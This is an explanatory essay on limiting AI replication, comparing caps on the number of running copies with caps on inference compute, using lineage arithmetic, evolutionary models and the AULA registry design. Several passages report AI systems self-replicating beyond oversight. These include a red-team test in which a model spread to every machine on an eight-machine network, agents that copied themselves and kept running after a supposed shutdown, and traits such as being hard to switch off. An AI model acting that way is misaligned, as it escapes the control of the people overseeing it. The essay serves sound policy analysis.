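# Limiting AI Replication by Number of Copies or by Inference Compute

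## Running copies, lineages and inference compute

Proposed limits on AI replication would restrict how far an AI system may multiply by running more copies of itself, so that it does not spread beyond what people can oversee or switch off. A limit can cap either the number of copies or the total computing power they use. The two are not interchangeable, because copies need different amounts of computing power and a developer can make them larger. What each limit permits depends on how AI models run on chips and on what counts as a copy.

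### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers called weights. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's nodes. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the results. Inference is running the finished model on an input to compute an output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, so one file of weights can serve any number of users.

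Training an AI model is expensive, but each additional copy costs almost nothing to make. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Training the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or about 240 years on a single chip. The resulting file is about 65 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of one 80-gigabyte chip. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about nine minutes.

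A stored copy of a model does no work until its owner loads the weights into the memory of a chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), and the chip has to stay busy for as long as the copy is working. Two copies working at full speed need roughly twice the chip time of one. The supply of chips therefore limits how many copies can work at once, and a developer that has just trained a model has plenty of chips. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) points out that the chips used for training can immediately run copies of the new model, and cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, that they could run "millions" at once.

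### Operations, chips and tokens

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one multiplication or one addition of two numbers. Most of a model's arithmetic consists of multiplying a number by a weight and adding the product to a running total. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to how that research group calculates computing power, counts each multiply-and-add as two FLOP.

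Engineers rate a chip by its operations per second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 of them, a million billion, when the numbers take up 16 bits each. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, which for an H100 at peak speed comes to 3.6 × 10^18 operations. Operations per second measure a rate, like kilowatts, while chip-hours measure an amount, like kilowatt-hours. A limit on computing power can use either measure.

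Data centres hold many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's peak rate on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. By this method, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a figure in operations per second is ambiguous by a factor of about two unless it specifies the number format. The rounded 16-bit figure of 10^15 operations per second per H100-equivalent is precise enough for comparing caps.

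Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words; the gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 of them. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) sets out how much arithmetic a token takes. Each active weight adds one multiplication and one addition. Attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on the earlier text, adds more, and this part grows with the length of that text. The word "active" matters because many models use only some of their weights for any given token. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights and uses 5.1 billion per token, so the weights account for about 10 billion operations per token. Leaving attention aside, the computing power that a running model takes up is roughly

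operations per second ≈ 2 × active weights × tokens per second.

A developer can enlarge a running copy by giving it more active weights, having it process more tokens per second, or both.

### What counts as one copy

In ordinary speech, a "copy" of a model can mean a file of weights, a server that has loaded the file, or a single conversation. Engineers often mean the server. *Vesta* (2026), a paper on scheduling requests to language models, describes a large service as a scheduler and a set of "GPU instances", each holding a replica of the model. The scheduler sends each incoming request to one instance.

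Each server handles many requests together, which engineers call batching. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes the procedure. In each step, the GPU reads the weights from its memory once and applies them to every request in the batch, and each request past its opening stage gains one token. Under continuous batching, requests join and leave between steps, so no request has to wait for the slowest one in the batch to finish.

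The KV cache keeps the conversations separate. It stores intermediate results from the text so far, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) explains that each active request has its own cache, which grows with every token. On the model that *Vesta* uses as its example, the cache for one 64,000-token conversation takes up 10 gigabytes.

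Operators batch requests because a GPU then produces much more output for little extra power. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) reports a test in which raising the load on a GPU server from 1 request per second to 16 increased output from 401 tokens per second to 1,494, while the GPU's power draw rose only from 662 watts to 802. Epoch AI calculated the effect of batching for a larger case, Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights (500 gigabytes), running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. It estimated that with inputs of 8,000 tokens, total output rises until the rack is serving about 870 users at once. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 users.

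That rack holds one set of weights and counts as one server, yet it handles 870 conversations at once. A rule allowing "one copy" would permit all 870 if a copy is a set of weights or a server, but only one if a copy is a conversation. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) note in *Where is the Mind?* that a service may send successive inputs from the same conversation to servers in different states, so a count of machines can also count one conversation several times.

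The philosophers Beckmann and Butlin ask where a mind would be if language models had one. They distinguish the model, the physical instance (a piece of hardware running the model) and the virtual instance (the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware). Of these three they favour the virtual instance, though they also defend two candidates based on the model's personas. David Chalmers takes a similar view in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, arguing that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation.

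In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that launches seventeen copies of itself to fix a home internet connection, and ask whether the law should count them as one agent or seventeen. Their answer depends on which copies pursue the same goals. That may be the right test for liability, but it is a poor one for a cap on copies, because an inspector would need to know the copies' goals before counting them.

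*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) forecasts how many mind-like AI systems there will be, which requires choosing a unit to count. Shiller counts the roles that systems fill, so one model on one cluster of GPUs holding conversations as a hundred virtual friends counts as a hundred. He also considers adding up the computation instead, which he notes avoids the question of identity altogether. Anyone drafting a limit on replication faces the same choice of unit.

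The conversation or task is the most useful thing to count when limiting copies, since each one can do separate work in parallel. An instance, or running copy, means one running process of a model with its own task and context, so a weight file that nobody is running is not an instance. The 870 conversations on the rack are 870 instances that share one stored set of weights, and the seventeen helpers are seventeen instances whatever their goals.

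### Lineages and the two caps

A limit must also specify which instances it covers. If it counted only instances running the same weight file, a developer could restart the count from zero by training the model a little further. A better unit is the lineage, which is a model together with its copies and the models derived from it.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes a legal registry of AI agents, contains a similar idea. It uses "replication" to mean that an AI agent creates another agent, either a copy of itself or a sub-agent with a different function, and the registry would list each registered new agent as a child entry. The registry would therefore track which agent created which, whereas a lineage tracks descent from a model. If an agent set up a helper that runs on another company's model, the helper would be a child entry in the registry but would belong to the other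 model's lineage.

A count cap limits how many instances a lineage may run at once. A compute cap limits the total inference compute (the computation used to run trained models) that a lineage may use per second or over a longer period.

### The example lineage

A lineage of 10,000 instances, each using one H100-equivalent, would use 10,000 H100-equivalents in total, or 10^19 operations per second. That is 240,000 chip-hours a day, so in just under nine days the lineage would use as much chip time as OpenAI used to train the larger gpt-oss model. It would take up about 0.6% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents.

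One H100-equivalent per instance is a plausible round number. The 72-chip rack in Epoch AI's calculation amounts to about 180 H100-equivalents. Divided among its users at the turning points above, that is about 0.2 per user with 8,000-token inputs and about 1.4 with 25,000-token inputs. These figures assume that the rack runs at full speed, giving every user hundreds of tokens per second. An instance running more slowly would need much less.

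Now suppose the lineage has reached a count cap of 10,000. Its developer cannot add an instance, but can replace every instance with one that is 100 times larger, for example by using a model with ten times the active weights and having it process ten times as many tokens per second. The lineage still complies, but it now uses a million H100-equivalents, or 10^21 operations per second. That is about as much as Epoch AI estimates for all of Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of 2025 (996,000). This is the growth loophole, in which a lineage grows under a cap by making its instances larger instead of more numerous.

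| Lineage | Instances | H100-equivalents per instance | Total H100-equivalents | Count cap of 10,000 instances | Compute cap of 10^19 operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | complies | complies |
| 100 times as many instances | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | breaks it | breaks it |
| Instances 100 times larger | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | complies | breaks it |

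Ord uses the same arithmetic with the number of chips held fixed. He calculates that if developers come to use 100 times more inference compute on each copy of a model, the chips they already have will run only a hundredth as many copies. Under a count cap, however, a developer that can get more chips may enlarge every instance and keep them all. The example lineage would need another 990,000 H100-equivalents to do this. It would need the same number to run a million small instances instead, which the count cap forbids.

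## What a limit on replication is meant to prevent

Whether the growth loophole is a fault in a count cap depends on what the cap is for. People who want to restrain AI replication have at least five harms in mind, and each grows with a different quantity. The table shows these quantities before and after the example lineage makes each of its 10,000 instances 100 times larger. The first row assumes that the lineage began as one of 100 equal lineages, and the oversight row assumes 100 human supervisors.

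| What the limit should do | Quantity that matters | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken selection for AIs that spread | Lineage's share of all AI compute | 1% | about 50% |
| Limit political weight | Votes, at one per instance | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit resource use | H100-equivalents in use | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Preserve human oversight | Instances per supervisor | 100 | 100 |
| Limit peak capability | H100-equivalents in the largest instance | 1 | 100 |

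Much of the thinking behind these aims is older than today's language models. It comes from a few writers who asked what would happen if computers could run minds as capable as people's. Their usual example is the whole brain emulation, which is software that copies one person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Emulations differ greatly from language models, but both are cheap to copy and need hardware to run on, so most of the reasoning about numbers of copies also applies to language models.

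### Political weight

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, consider AIs that have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. If such AIs had equal political rights and could copy themselves quickly, they would soon outvote humans and control welfare payments and property law. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves at will, countries would amend their constitutions so that elections did not go to whoever could afford the most voting clones. One amendment they suggest would make the creator of a duplicate share a vote with it.

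Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either modify one-person-one-vote or regulate the production of minds. They add that the law might give illegally mass-replicated copies less political power than similar minds created legally, which would weaken the incentive to make illegal copies.

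The harm from copies voting grows with the number of instances, so a cap on copies suits it. A lineage of 10,000 instances has at most 10,000 votes, and no instance gains a second vote by becoming larger. Making all the copies in a lineage share one vote would prevent this harm without a cap, because copying would gain the lineage no extra votes.

A count cap fits this concern less well if votes are not allotted one per copy. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes a society of emulations and concludes that one vote per emulation would work badly. He thinks that weighting votes by speed is feasible, though it would require intrusive monitoring. He also estimates that the hardware cost of running an emulation is proportional to its speed, probably from a millionth of human speed to a million times human speed. If both points hold, a speed-weighted vote is roughly a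 compute-weighted vote, and a lineage under a count cap could gain votes by running its instances faster.

Voting is not the only source of political influence. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that free speech may need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may restrict the speech of billionaires. Those laws exist because a billionaire has only one vote but can also use money to influence politics.

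### Resource use

A worry about resources often looks like a worry about population. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an emulated contract lawyer who is neutral about having copies of herself around. She agrees to be copied as long as the copy can earn enough to find its life worth living, even if it must repay a loan for its hardware. A few lawyers who reason this way would keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law fell nearly to the lowest any of them would accept. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working could be copies of one person.

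Shulman and Bostrom argue that the same process could undermine a basic income. If digital minds had the same claim to it as people, their fast-growing population would exhaust the budget, and equal payments would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. Payments meant to give equal benefit would be no better for humans, because the money that buys a person one more day might buy a digital mind a year. Shulman and Bostrom mention two measures a society might adopt if people could have a baby every few minutes. It could set a quota on reproduction permits, or require parents to post a bond that covers the child's needs.

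A quota of permits caps the number of minds, so it protects the budget only while each new mind needs about the same amount. But Shulman and Bostrom themselves point out that a digital mind with more hardware can run faster and so fit more subjective years into a calendar year, and that at low speeds the gain is nearly proportional to the spending on hardware. A fixed population of minds could therefore absorb a growing supply of chips for a long time.

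They also consider minds ranging from insect-like ones to giants with more computing throughput than all of humanity. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of a mind, a given budget produces the most welfare when spent on vast numbers of tiny minds. If welfare grows faster than cost, the budget is best spent on a few giants, which would have the strongest claim on resources but make up very little of a headcount.

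A limit meant to protect resources therefore works best when it is set in terms of the resource itself, such as inference compute, electricity or money. The bond comes closer to this than the permit because its size can depend on the needs of the particular mind. Shulman and Bostrom's compromise between humans and digital minds is also stated in terms of resources. They compare giving humans all resources, none, or 0.01%, and find the last option nearly ideal by both sides' standards because digital minds could create so much wealth. That option does not fix the number of digital minds.

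### Human oversight

If one person can follow the work of 100 instances, the example lineage needs 100 supervisors, and a lineage ten times as large needs 1,000. Training a supervisor takes longer than making a copy, so a cap on the number of copies can keep each supervisor from having too many instances to follow. Competition pushes firms to give each supervisor more instances. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how firms might at first check their AIs' work carefully, then remove the checks for efficiency after months or years without a needed correction. A firm that kept the checks would fall behind firms that removed them.

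The number of instances per supervisor is a good measure only as long as instances stay about equally busy, because a supervisor's load also depends on how fast the instances work. In the earlier example, part of the hundredfold enlargement came from processing ten times as many tokens per second. Each supervisor would still have 100 instances to watch, but ten times as much text to read. As an extreme illustration, Hendrycks writes that computer hardware runs at least a million times faster than neurons, so an AI could have the equivalent of 11 days for every second a person needs to think. This figure is a poor forecast of how fast AIs will think, because it compares switching speeds, and a transistor does much less per switch than a neuron does per firing.

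The rest of the increase came from giving the model ten times as many active weights. This doesn't add to the volume of text, although a more capable model's work may be harder to judge. Tokens or actions per supervisor would measure the load on supervisors more accurately than the number of instances or their compute.

AIs could do some of the supervising. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital inspector that has full access to a private computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes how one saved mind with trusted values could be copied enough times to watch every other resident individually. These inspectors are running copies too. If a cap on the number of copies includes them, each inspector leaves room for one fewer copy doing other work. If the cap exempts them,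 regulators need a way to verify that an instance labeled as an inspector really is one.

### Peak capability

The last row of the table concerns what the strongest single system can do. Hendrycks describes what he calls an AI Leviathan, in which many AIs cooperate to restrain any one that tries to dominate the others. This works only while no agent is stronger than the rest combined. He doubts that this is safe to assume, because power and wealth often concentrate heavily at the top.

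A count cap does not constrain an agent of this kind. A compute cap does, but it sets only a high upper bound on the agent's size. The example lineage could put its whole budget of 10^19 operations per second into one instance 10,000 times as large as those it had before. Moving a fixed budget into fewer, larger instances is called consolidation. Whether the one large instance could do more than the many small ones depends on how capability scales.

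It is also unclear what should count as a single system. Shulman's paper concerns superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He expects such groups to be more productive than self-interested individuals, partly because a member would agree to be deleted once its task was done, freeing its hardware for a fresh copy. A lineage of 10,000 modest instances cooperating this way might be a stronger system than any one large instance elsewhere. Anyone concerned with the strongest single system therefore has to consider both the size of instances and how well they work together.

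### Selection for AIs that spread

It is least obvious which quantity to limit for the remaining aim. Hendrycks argues that natural selection will shape AIs whether or not anybody plans it. He relies on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs already meet all three, because users adapt models to different purposes, developers base new models on old ones, and customers adopt some models more than others.

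A trait can help an AI spread without being good for people. Being useful helps, but so does only appearing useful or being hard to switch off. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if nobody regulates these dynamics, whatever reproduces best in the very short run will override the values of governments and electorates. On this view, a limit on replication should reduce how much such traits help an AI spread.

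A standard result of evolutionary theory, the Price equation, makes that link precise. In its simple form it is

change in mean z = Cov(w, z) / mean w.

Here z is some trait, and w is fitness, the ratio of a lineage's size after a period to its size before. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when lineages with more of the trait tend to grow more. The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait during copying, which is zero if descendants inherit the trait unchanged. Hendrycks points out that the equation doesn't refer to genetics or biology. It also doesn't specify how to measure a lineage's size, so anyone using it has to decide whether to count individuals or something else.

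Suppose two lineages each have 10,000 instances, and each instance uses one H100-equivalent. The first lineage tends to acquire extra chips, so its z is 1, and the second does not, so its z is 0. The mean of z is 0.5. The first lineage then makes its instances four times as large. If fitness is measured by the number of instances, both lineages have a fitness of 1, the covariance between fitness and z is zero, and the mean of z stays at 0.5.

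Counted by compute, the fitnesses are 4 and 1, with a mean of 2.5. The covariance is the mean of wz (2) minus the product of the means of w and z (1.25), or 0.75. Dividing this by the mean fitness gives a change of 0.3. The mean of z therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.8, meaning the lineage with the trait now has 80% of the compute instead of 50%.

Both calculations are correct, and the right one to use depends on what determines who grows next. In the economics of copying, that is resources. In a 1994 essay, Hanson predicted that selection among uploads, his term then for emulations, would favour those with the most long-run wealth for buying new copies. Uploads who were shy about copying would lose out. Those who copied wildly because they liked having many copies would be more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and population. On this account, numbers alone are a misleading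 guide to success.

In Shulman's account, emulations multiply until the rising cost of renting computers meets their falling wages. Then even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for the machines they need. Hendrycks, in a table that contrasts his view with older ones, describes AIs as improving their fitness to use more free energy or to have their information occupy more space and time. Measuring the fitness of AI lineages by their share of compute is a natural way to express what all three accounts have in common, though none of them proposes it.

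### Global caps and per-lineage caps

A government could not stop this competition by fixing the total amount of AI in the world. The Moran process, a standard model of a population of constant size, shows why. Suppose a treaty divides all permitted inference compute into 100 equal units. At each step, one unit is chosen to be copied, with probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces a unit picked at random. The total stays at 100 units, but the mix of types changes until one type holds them all.

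Let one unit carry a variant with fitness r = 1.1, so that it is 10% more likely to be copied than each of the other 99. The chance that its descendants end up with everything is

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^100),

which comes to about 9%. A variant with no advantage would have a chance of 1%. The gap widens if the variant starts with a larger foothold. With ten units out of 100 its chance is 61%, against 10% for a neutral variant, and with 50 units it is 99%, against 50%. A single new variant will still usually die out. But if developers keep producing such variants, and each one appears after the last has vanished, there is a better than even chance that one of the first eight takes over.

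Strong selection can therefore still occur under a global cap. The cap even makes competition between lineages more direct, because once it is reached, a lineage can grow only if others shrink.

A per-lineage cap, by contrast, prevents a variant that belongs to a single lineage from taking over. If no lineage may hold more than 10 of the 100 units, a full population always contains at least ten lineages. The Price equation gives the same result. A lineage that has reached its limit has a fitness of at most 1, however good it is at spreading, and once all the lineages are at their limits the covariance is zero.

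This has two weaknesses. The first is that a trait can spread from one lineage to another. Hendrycks stresses that evolution by natural selection does not require reproduction, only that later individuals resemble earlier ones, and imitation is enough for that. If developers copy a successful trait from one another, ten separate lineages could all end up with it, so a cap that preserves separate lineages may not preserve variety in their traits.

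The second is that the cap has to use the right unit. Suppose 100 lineages each run 10,000 instances, the maximum under a count cap, and each instance uses one H100-equivalent. If one lineage then makes its instances a hundred times larger, it still has 1% of the instances and complies with the cap, but it uses 1,000,000 H100-equivalents while the other 99 together use 990,000. If compute is a fair guide to strength, Hendrycks's coalition of cooperating AIs becomes useless at that point.

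### Doubts about restraining competition

In a 1994 essay, Hanson doubts that anyone should try to stop copying. Without a world government or strong international agreements, a ban would only delay the technology until some other country developed it, and even a world government might miss covert copying. Delay would also make the change more sudden and more unequal, because computers would be cheaper by the time the technology arrived, and copies of the first few dozen uploads might then fill almost every job.

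He also argues that copying raises total wealth, so it could leave nearly everyone better off if ordinary people owned a share of the gains. If politicians must act, he would rather they taxed uploads and copies and compensated those who lose out, though he warns against especially heavy taxes. In *The Age of Em* he accepts that strong global coordination could regulate copying, but says it would need strong surveillance, which he considers hard to manage.

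Shulman shares the worry about enforcement but draws a different lesson. An economy of emulations might double in size within weeks, so a country that restricted them could quickly fall behind one that did not. Countries with restrictions would then drop them or lose power to the country without them. He concludes that only a "singleton", a scheme of global governance strong enough to control evolutionary pressures, could prevent this.

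Shulman fears that superorganisms might dominate an unregulated market, but he also thinks they would make a singleton easier to build. A superorganism can avoid excess reproduction without a law forcing it to, and rival superorganisms could enforce a treaty with joint teams of inspectors. Each inspector would regularly return to a saved state, so that nothing it had learned could be used in an attack.

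Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Shulman overrates shared values. He argued that organisms and firms achieve strong loyalty on small scales but much less on large ones, and that keeping values aligned across a large group takes effort and reduces flexibility. Copies that adapt to different tasks may be hard to merge again, while a group that relies on short-lived copies of one central mind would innovate less. Property rights, contracts and trade would deliver most of the gains more efficiently. Copies could agree before their creation that their lives would end when they could no longer pay for their hardware.

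If Hanson is right, a single lineage is less likely to dominate, and a per-lineage cap guards against a smaller danger. But his reply does little to address the worry about selection, because copies that respect each other's property still compete for hardware, and he expects that competition to change which values are common.

Hendrycks takes the opposite side and wants governments and companies to extinguish competitive pressures. He cites treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as evidence that rivals can agree on limits. His position is less absolute than his title suggests, because he accepts that how strong selection will be is an open question. He writes that anyone who expects weak selection has to argue that AIs will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents and that competition will be mild. A reader who believes those things has little reason to want a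 cap for this purpose. Neither Hendrycks nor Hanson measures the strength of selection, so their disagreement depends on how far economic and biological reasoning applies to AI.

Hanson's objections about enforcement apply to caps on either copies or compute, and his preferred alternative, a tax, would also have to be set per copy or per unit of compute. A tax per copy would push owners towards fewer, larger copies, while a tax per unit of compute would be the same for 10,000 small instances as for 100 instances each 100 times as large.

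### Is growth a kind of reproduction?

Counting by compute treats a lineage that gets bigger as equivalent to one that has more offspring. Biologists have argued for decades over whether this is legitimate, because growth and reproduction are hard to tell apart in many organisms. Botanists call everything that has grown from one seed a genet, and a single stem or shoot that could live on its own a ramet. Pando, a stand of quaking aspen in Utah, has tens of thousands of trunks that share one root system and one set of genes. When it grows another trunk, the number of ramets goes up by one and the number of genets stays the same. An AI instance resembles a ramet, and a lineage resembles a genet, though a lineage is broader because it includes descendants that developers have modified.

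The ecologist Daniel Janzen took this further in a 1977 article on dandelions and aphids. Many dandelions make seeds without fertilisation, so the plants in a field may be genetic copies of one parent. Janzen proposed treating all of these scattered plants as one individual, comparable to a large tree without a trunk. On his view, a new dandelion from such a seed is part of that individual's growth. He treated an aphid clone, which multiplies through the summer without mating, in the same way. If the same view held for AI, a lineage that added a thousand identical instances and a lineage that made its one instance a thousand times larger would both have grown. A rule that forbade only the first would be hard to justify on evolutionary grounds.

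Leigh Van Valen, another evolutionary biologist, suggested in the 1970s that energy is the proper measure of fitness. Counting individuals does not help compare an aphid with an oak, but one can ask how much of the available energy each kind of organism controls, and whether its share is rising or falling. For AI lineages, the counterpart would be electricity, or the computing it powers. Van Valen's measure deliberately counts growth and multiplication equally. It is a proposal about how to measure fitness, and many biologists still count offspring.

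In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith defends the distinction between reproduction, which makes a new individual, and growth, which makes more of the same one. The clearest cases of reproduction pass through a bottleneck such as a single fertilised cell. A mutation in that cell reaches every part of the body that develops from it, so each new individual gives selection something new to act on. A new branch on a tree gives selection much less, because a mutation in the branch does not spread to the rest of the tree.

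His distinction does not match the one between the two caps. Adding an instance with the same weights introduces no new variation, and neither does running an existing instance faster. Replacing a model with a larger one does, because developers have to train the larger model, and its behaviour may differ from its predecessor's in ways that then appear in every instance. By this test, switching to a larger model, which is a common way of enlarging an instance, looks more like reproduction than plain copying does.

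The dispute matters more for where new variants come from than for what happens to existing ones, whose shares shift whenever some grow faster than others. A large oak shades the ground around it and drops more acorns than a small one, whether or not its growth counts as reproduction. Likewise, a lineage with more chips can run more experiments and train more successors. A critic of Janzen can therefore accept that growth affects selection, as long as growth brings in resources that later help produce descendants.

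### The growth argument

Together, these points support an argument about count caps:

1. Selection among AI lineages follows their shares of the resources that AIs need to run and to produce successors.
2. A lineage can raise its share by enlarging its instances, just as it can by adding instances.
3. A count cap limits the number of instances and leaves their size free.
4. So a cap on number alone leaves selection running.

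The third premise is true by definition, so a critic has to dispute one of the first two. The first comes from Hanson's and Shulman's economics, and it is weakest when designs are imitated. A small lineage whose design everyone copies can be very influential while using few chips, and a large lineage may produce no successors that anyone wants. Resource share is a good guide to selection when AIs, or the firms that own them, have to pay for hardware out of what they earn, but a worse one when a government or a wealthy owner keeps an unproductive lineage running for other reasons.

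As the case of the two lineages showed, the second premise is a matter of arithmetic for the size of the share, but keeping that share is harder. A larger instance has to earn enough to cover its running costs, and whether it earns as much per chip as several smaller ones depends on the task. Where larger instances earn less, a lineage would lose income by using them, and a count cap would slow selection to the extent of that loss. The conclusion requires only that the loss sometimes be small enough for larger instances to be worthwhile.

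A count cap can still limit votes, and it can still help supervisors as long as instances do not become much busier. But it cannot hold lineages at equal shares of compute. Suppose the two lineages above are both at a count cap of 10,000, and the first repeats its fourfold enlargement twice more. Its share of their combined compute rises from 80% to 94% and then to 98%, though each lineage still has 10,000 instances. The second lineage can keep its half only by enlarging its own instances at the same pace.

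## Limiting the number of running copies

Let N(t) be the number of a lineage's instances running at time t, and N_max the limit. A count cap then requires that

N(t) ≤ N_max at every time t.

For the example lineage, N_max is 10,000. The rule is harder to apply than to write down, because a regulator has to decide what counts as a running copy, when to count it, and whose total it counts toward.

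### Drawing up the rule

A helper that an agent launches is an instance in its own right, so it adds one to N, just as the agent does.

It is less obvious when to count an instance. While an instance waits for a person's reply, its operator can move its context out of the chip's memory and load it again later. A paused instance uses almost no computing power, so it makes sense to count only instances whose context is loaded. But a cap on loaded instances only loosely limits how many AI characters exist. In his forecast of digital minds, Shiller assumes that a virtual friend is active for six hours a week, or one hour in 28. If users spread their conversations evenly over the week, 10,000 running instances could sustain 280,000 such friends.

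Turnover has a similar effect. If each instance ran for one minute before another took its place, the example lineage would run 14.4 million instances a day without exceeding its cap. If the number of new agents matters as well as the number running at once, the rate of creation also needs a limit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026), a design for a network of agents that belong to one person, includes both kinds of limit. Software may create new agents only within a quota approved by the owner and at a limited rate, and each new agent stays in quarantine until activation. One stated aim is to prevent the agents from exhausting the available computing power, but a quota does that only if the agents stay about the same size.

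A regulator also has to decide which models belong to the lineage. If only models that reuse the old weights count, a developer could train a larger successor from scratch, start a new lineage, and be allowed another 10,000 instances. To prevent this, the rule would also have to count successors that the same developer trains from scratch.

### The replication policy in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

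The most detailed current design for limiting copies is probably the replication policy in the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), the scheme behind the registry that *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes. Under AULA, every AI agent has a registry entry that ties it to a legally responsible person. Machine-readable legal documents state what the agent may do, and software called the legal interlock checks each act against them before it takes effect. The interlock can allow an act, deny it, or escalate it to the responsible person for a decision.

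The interlock's checks cover the creation of new agents. A new agent is called a "replicant", and an agent together with its replicants forms a "collection". The policy specifies whether an agent may replicate and for what purpose, how many replicants it may create, how many levels of delegation may follow, and which models and machines the replicants may run on. An agent must register each replicant at the moment of creation. Each replicant's credential derives from its creator's, so revoking the first agent's credential disables every replicant below it.

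The limit on depth does much of the work. If each agent may create b replicants and the chain may go d levels deep, the agent at the top can have up to

b + b² + … + b^d

descendants. With 20 replicants each and three levels, that comes to 8,420, and a fourth level raises it to 168,420. A single total for the whole collection would be easier to set correctly.

Each replicant also has a permission ceiling that prevents it from doing anything its creator could not, but this doesn't limit the group as a whole. *AuthorityLens* (2026) measured how much an agent can do alone, as a share of a fixed set of possible outcomes. The main assistant in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, scored 0.764 in two of its modes and 1.000 with full access, and every assistant it launched scored the same. In one configuration of OpenCode, another coding tool, a helper meant only to explore code could bring about all 537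 outcomes that the main agent could. Some helpers had much less power, such as one in Google's Gemini tool that scored 0.115. Generally, each copy of an agent gets the agent's full authority, not a share of it. If an agent that may spend $1,000 makes nine copies with the same ceiling, the ten of them may spend $10,000. AULA therefore adds ceilings on the group's total.

The policy also limits how often a collection may escalate decisions to its responsible person. If requests exceed this limit, the interlock narrows what the collection may do or suspends further replication until the person has caught up. An agent may not approve requests from its own replicants. Human review capacity therefore limits the number of copies. If a person can review R requests a day and each instance makes e requests a day, the collection can have at most R/e instances. Someone who can review 200 requests a day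 could oversee 100 instances that each make two, but only ten that each make 20.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a reason for such a limit. It models a reviewer who becomes less careful as requests pile up. A system that escalates too little allows dangerous acts on its own, but past a certain point, escalating more makes the outcome less safe because the reviewer approves dangerous acts without looking properly. The paper stresses that this result follows from its assumption that reviewers tire. The result still needs to be tested on real people.

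Besides capping the number of copies, AULA's documents set "value ceilings", which limit how much an agent can spend, including on computing power. An instance 100 times as large costs about 100 times as much to run, so a tight enough ceiling would close the growth loophole. But the ceilings apply to a collection, which belongs to one responsible person. If a thousand companies each deploy the same model, they have a thousand collections, and nobody adds up the total across the lineage. The companies also set their own limits, subject to any minimum standard in law. The policy therefore works more like a firm's internal control than a limit on how far one model may spread.

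It also does not reach copies that nobody registers. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a test by Anthropic's Frontier Red Team in which an openly available model spread to every machine on an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The team had made it trivial to break into each machine, so the result shows that the model could install and run itself but is little evidence of its hacking ability. Under AULA, registered businesses would refuse to deal with unregistered agents, which would make it harder for such copies to buy computing power or sell their work. How well this works depends on how many businesses take part, and the simulations its designers plan have not yet been run.

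### Why count individuals

A limit on the number of copies is easier to explain to the public than a limit on computing power, and it fits better with existing institutions, which deal with individuals. A manager supervises a certain number of staff, a registry has one entry per company or vehicle, courts hold a particular defendant liable, and each citizen has one vote.

Counting running copies can also reveal copies that should not exist. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an organisation that believes it has shut down some agents when in fact they have copied themselves and kept running. The organisation may still be responsible for what they do, although nobody is overseeing them. If its register lists 10,000 instances and its servers are running 10,050, then 50 are unaccounted for. A total for computing power would show this less clearly, because the computing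 used by 50 extra instances would look much like an ordinary rise in demand.

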